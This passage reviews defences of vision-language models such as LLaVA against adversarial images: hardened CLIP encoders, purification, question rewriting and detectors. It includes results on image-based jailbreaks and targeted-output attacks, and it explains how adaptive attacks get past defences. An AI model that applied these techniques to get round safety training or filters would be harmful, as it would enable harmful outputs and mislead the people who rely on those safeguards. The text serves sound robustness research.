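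The formula has to include the original embedding because an encoder could otherwise be perfectly stable by giving every picture the same vector, which would make it useless. The unaltered photograph is also among the permitted images, so a low loss means that its embedding has hardly changed. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

An earlier method, TeCoA, lacks this property. It trains the encoder to classify altered ImageNet photographs correctly, using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and the class names. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the training treats the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0) as equivalent, although the second would make a linear projection layer's output three times as large. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 55.2 with TeCoA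 and to 65.0 with FARE, the newer method from Schlarmann and colleagues.

### What the hardened encoder stopped

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B write six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 photographs for each. With the ordinary encoder, image changes of at most 2/255 succeeded in all 150 cases. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded, even at 4/255. These are teacher-forcing attacks because they aim for an exact reply. The researchers optimised new images through each hardened encoder, so the test was adaptive, meaning that the attack took the defence into account.

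They conclude that hidden attacks of this kind are no longer possible, but the test can't establish that. Even if the 150 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A stronger attack might also do better. On the ordinary encoder, the same attack succeeded much less often with a twentieth of the optimisation steps, so an encoder can appear robust only because the attack stopped too early.

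Making the model give a wrong answer remained fairly easy. Changes of 4/255 reduced the FARE model's caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 68.3% to 30.5%. Under the same conditions, the ordinary model scored 3.1 on captions and zero on VQAv2. The new encoder therefore helped considerably, but an attacker could still turn more than half of the FARE model's correct answers into wrong ones.

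The researchers also repeated Qi and colleagues' jailbreak, which combines a constrained image with a teacher-forced loss on the 66 hostile sentences. They again optimised a new image for each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful instructions LLaVA-1.5 followed.

| Budget | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
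| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Both hardened encoders resisted the attack well at 32/255, eight times the budget they were trained for. At 64/255 the protection was clearly weaker. The FARE model followed seven more instructions at 64/255 than at 32/255, and six of these asked for attacks on people's identity, which is also the subject of many of the 66 sentences. The larger budget had almost no additional effect on instructions about other subjects.

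Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. It used only 40 instructions and an attack from 2023. The first row also shows that LLaVA followed about a third of the instructions without any attack. A better encoder cannot fix this, because it does not teach the language model to refuse.

### Adding captions to the training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July 2026, keep FARE's loss and add a second one based on captions. For each altered photograph, the new loss compares its similarity to the correct caption with its similarity to the closest wrong caption in the same batch:

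L = max( similarity to wrong caption − similarity to right caption + 0.2, 0 )

If the picture's similarity is 0.25 to the right caption and 0.20 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.15. The loss reaches zero only when the right caption leads by at least 0.2. The aim is to preserve both the picture's meaning and the exact position of its embedding.

The researchers trained their encoder at 4/255 on COCO photographs, retrained FARE on the same data, and tested both in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption scores below are averages over two datasets, and the accuracies (in percent) are averages over four sets of questions.

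| Budget | Captions: ordinary CLIP | Captions: FARE | Captions: dual | Questions: ordinary CLIP | Questions: FARE | Questions: dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 102.4 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| 4/255 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 32.7 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.4 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |

The second loss improved accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and caption scores by about two. It protected the model less than FARE's loss when each was used alone, so most of the benefit still comes from keeping the original embedding.

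The loss of performance on ordinary pictures is much larger than this improvement. Compared with ordinary CLIP, the dual method lowered the clean caption score by 21% and the average accuracy on questions by 7.8 percentage points. The largest drop was in reading text, where accuracy on TextVQA fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. A developer whose users mostly upload documents or screenshots might reasonably choose ordinary CLIP instead.

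The attacks in this paper were untargeted. They made answers worse without aiming for a particular reply, so they belong to none of the three families. The paper does not state clearly whether the researchers optimised the images through each hardened encoder. The large losses suggest they did, because images made on ordinary CLIP did almost no damage to the hardened encoders in *Robust CLIP*.

### Larger changes and other routes to the language model

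Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't guarantee robustness, even within the perturbation budget used in training. Certified defences prove robustness, but only to changes up to a stated size. Qi and colleagues add that such methods require too much computation for models this large and mostly assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model's output is open-ended.

A user who wants to jailbreak their own conversation can ignore limits on how much the image may change, or replace part of it with a patch. Neither of the two fine-tuning papers reports a jailbreak with unlimited changes.

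Embedding matching is impossible to prevent when the attacker can change the image without limit, because the attacker can upload the target picture itself, which matches the target embedding exactly. An encoder that describes ordinary pictures correctly must give this picture the forbidden subject's embedding. A more robust encoder can therefore ensure that any picture with that embedding looks like its subject, but only the language model or a separate filter can block discussion of that subject.

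A more robust encoder can help even if an attack's success depends mainly on the language model, as some of the evidence on jailbreaks suggests. An image can influence the language model only through its input vectors, and a hardened encoder reduces how far an attacker can move them. Suppose a language model starts to write the attacker's sentence once these vectors have moved by 5 units. If a pixel change of 4/255 moves them by 20 units with the ordinary encoder and by 2 with the hardened one, hardening the encoder stops the attack, although the language model is as easy to steer as before. If the effect grew in proportion to the pixel change, a change of 16/255 would move the vectors by 8 units with the hardened encoder, and the attack would work again.

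The 150 failed attempts to dictate a reply fit this account. The researchers had not modified the language model, yet the attacker could no longer steer it with small changes to the image. Optimised text would still reach the language model without passing through the encoder. Schlarmann et al. and Wang et al. both acknowledge that the language side remains undefended.

### Why an old attack makes a new defence look strong

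For a defence, the result that matters is the worst one that any permitted image can produce. If S(x) is the defended model's score on image x, and B is the set of permitted images, then for every image x′ that someone tests,

min S(x) ≤ S(x′),  where the minimum is over all x in B

A test can therefore only set an upper limit on robustness. In a non-adaptive test, the attacker chooses x′ because the undefended model does badly on it. The defended model responds to pixels differently, so a different image may be worst for it, and the upper limit may be far too high.

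*Robust CLIP* reports both kinds of test for one defence. Schlarmann and colleagues gave images optimised on ordinary LLaVA to the version with the FARE encoder, and the caption score was 105.3, about the same as for unaltered photographs. When they optimised new images through the FARE encoder with the same budget of 4/255, the score was 40.9. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the attack did no harm.

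Adaptive attacks take more work when a defence makes random choices or blocks the gradient. The attacker can handle randomness by averaging the loss over many random choices. If a step blocks the gradient, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of it, as Rando and colleagues did, but if the approximation is poor, the attack may fail and the defence will look more robust than it is. So although an adaptive test is more informative than a non-adaptive one, it still gives only an upper limit on the defence's robustness.

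### Cleaning the picture first

Instead of changing the encoder, a developer can try to remove the attack from the picture. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, a purification method that mixes the image with random noise and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a natural-looking picture. The noisy image is

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where η is random noise. The noise should drown out the precise pixel pattern the attack depends on, and the generator should put back only what normally appears in pictures. The table gives the percentage of MiniGPT-4's replies that Perspective API rated toxic, for three values of the noise weight √(1 − α). An unaltered panda produced 34.8%.

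| Attack image | Not purified | Noise weight 0.25 | Noise weight 0.5 | Noise weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

Purification worked best on the most heavily altered images, the opposite of adversarial fine-tuning. Every setting brought toxicity for the unconstrained image back to about the level of the ordinary panda. Purification was least effective on the image with the smallest change, 16/255, where the weakest noise left 49.8% of replies toxic and the strongest left 48.1%.

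The results don't follow a simple pattern, and there are too few attack images to explain why. The panda image used for comparison had not been purified, so the comparison can't show how much useful detail purification removes from ordinary pictures.

These images belong to the constrained and teacher-forcing families, apart from the last, which had no constraint. The attacker optimised each image without knowing that anyone would purify it, so the test was not adaptive. Qi and colleagues warn that a more careful adaptive attack might get past the purification.

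### Asking the question in several ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, April 2026) alters the question and leaves the picture and the model unchanged. A separate language model, which never sees the picture, rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all 15. The separate model then combines each set of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer.

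Voting helps if the attack fails on different versions of the question independently. If each version has a 70% chance of a correct answer, a majority of five is correct about 84% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the picture misleads the model in the same way every time. Even when the failures are independent, voting hurts if each version has only a 40% chance of a correct answer, because the majority is then correct about 32% of the time.

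On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pixel changes of at most 2/255, the method raised accuracy on VQA-v2 questions from 44.5% to 75.4%, while a FARE encoder reached 70.3%. Unlike FARE, the method did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 86.2% without it and 87.1% with it. FARE did better on captions under attack. The full method took 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger LLaVA model instead of 4.5.

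Xu and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which they optimised images against the average loss over many rewritten and split questions. Accuracy on VQA-v2 fell only to between 70% and 74%. However, the attack that accounted for both rewriting and splitting did less damage than the attacks that accounted for only one of them. A well-optimised attack on the complete defence should have been at least as effective, so the strongest possible attack would probably do more damage than this one did.

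The basic attack looks weak too. At 8/255, the undefended model still answered 39% of the questions correctly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same LLaVA model scored zero on VQAv2 at that budget, and Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its score to zero at 4/255. Differences in how the papers' questions were prepared and scored are unlikely to explain such a large gap. JPEG compression alone also restored accuracy to 68% at 2/255, which suggests that the attack relied on fragile detail.

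All these attacks were designed to cause wrong answers, so the results don't cover any of the three families. A universal image would be a much harder test. If it produced the same reply to almost any question, as Bailey and colleagues' images do, that reply could win every vote. Rewriting a harmful request also leaves it harmful, so a model that complies because of the image may comply with all five versions.

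### Detecting the altered picture

A detector can reject an adversarial image without making the model more robust. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each picture with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. An ordinary picture of a ship should be consistently similar to related descriptions, and a slight blur or shift should hardly change those similarities. The detector summarises these properties in 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the picture as clean or adversarial.

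Performance here is the chance that the detector gives a random altered picture a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would achieve 50%. In non-adaptive tests with five types of attack, performance ranged from 91.0% to nearly 100%. A detector trained on PGD images alone still reached at least 90.1% on the four other types.

The detector did much worse against adaptive attacks, which also tried to evade it. Its averages over three types of adaptive attack were 79.3% on the CIFAR-10 image collection and 83.8% on STL-10. The non-adaptive averages for the same general type of encoder were 99.5% and 98.6%. The two tests differed in other details, so the adaptive attack may not account for the whole drop.

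Even against non-adaptive attacks, the detector may not be accurate enough for a busy service. In one test, it caught 92.9% of altered images but wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If 10 of every 10,000 uploads were adversarial, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested image classifiers built on CLIP-type models against attacks meant to cause misclassification. None of the attacks came from the three families, and the tests did not involve a language model writing replies. Embedding matching might be particularly hard to detect this way, because it aims to give the altered picture almost the same embedding as a real one, and the detector's comparisons all start from the embedding. The blur and shift tests might still reveal it.

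### What a convincing test would include

The researchers would first need to show that each attack succeeds almost every time on the undefended model, optimising until more steps and new starting points no longer help. They should then optimise each attack again through the complete defended system, including any purification, question rewriting or detector. An image should count as a success only if it passes every part of the defence and still produces the harmful reply.

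A test of a hardened encoder should include all three families of attack, because each could defeat the defence in a different way. For embedding matching, the attacker should compute the target with the hardened encoder and match the patch vectors that the language model receives. FARE's training formula uses CLIP's single embedding for the whole image, so it protects the patch vectors only indirectly.

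The budgets should run from 4/255 to no limit, with patches as a separate case. The unlimited case is a useful check on embedding matching because the undisguised target picture is a known solution. If an optimised image does worse than that picture, the search has failed, and the result is only weak evidence about the defence. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea when they tested text attacks on problems with known answers.

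To find out how much the encoder contributes, the researchers could put the same hardened encoder in front of several language models, some with much stronger safety training than others. They would need to report how often each complies without an attack, and how much accuracy it loses on ordinary photographs and on pictures of text. They should also release the defended models' weights so that people with no stake in the defence can try to break it.
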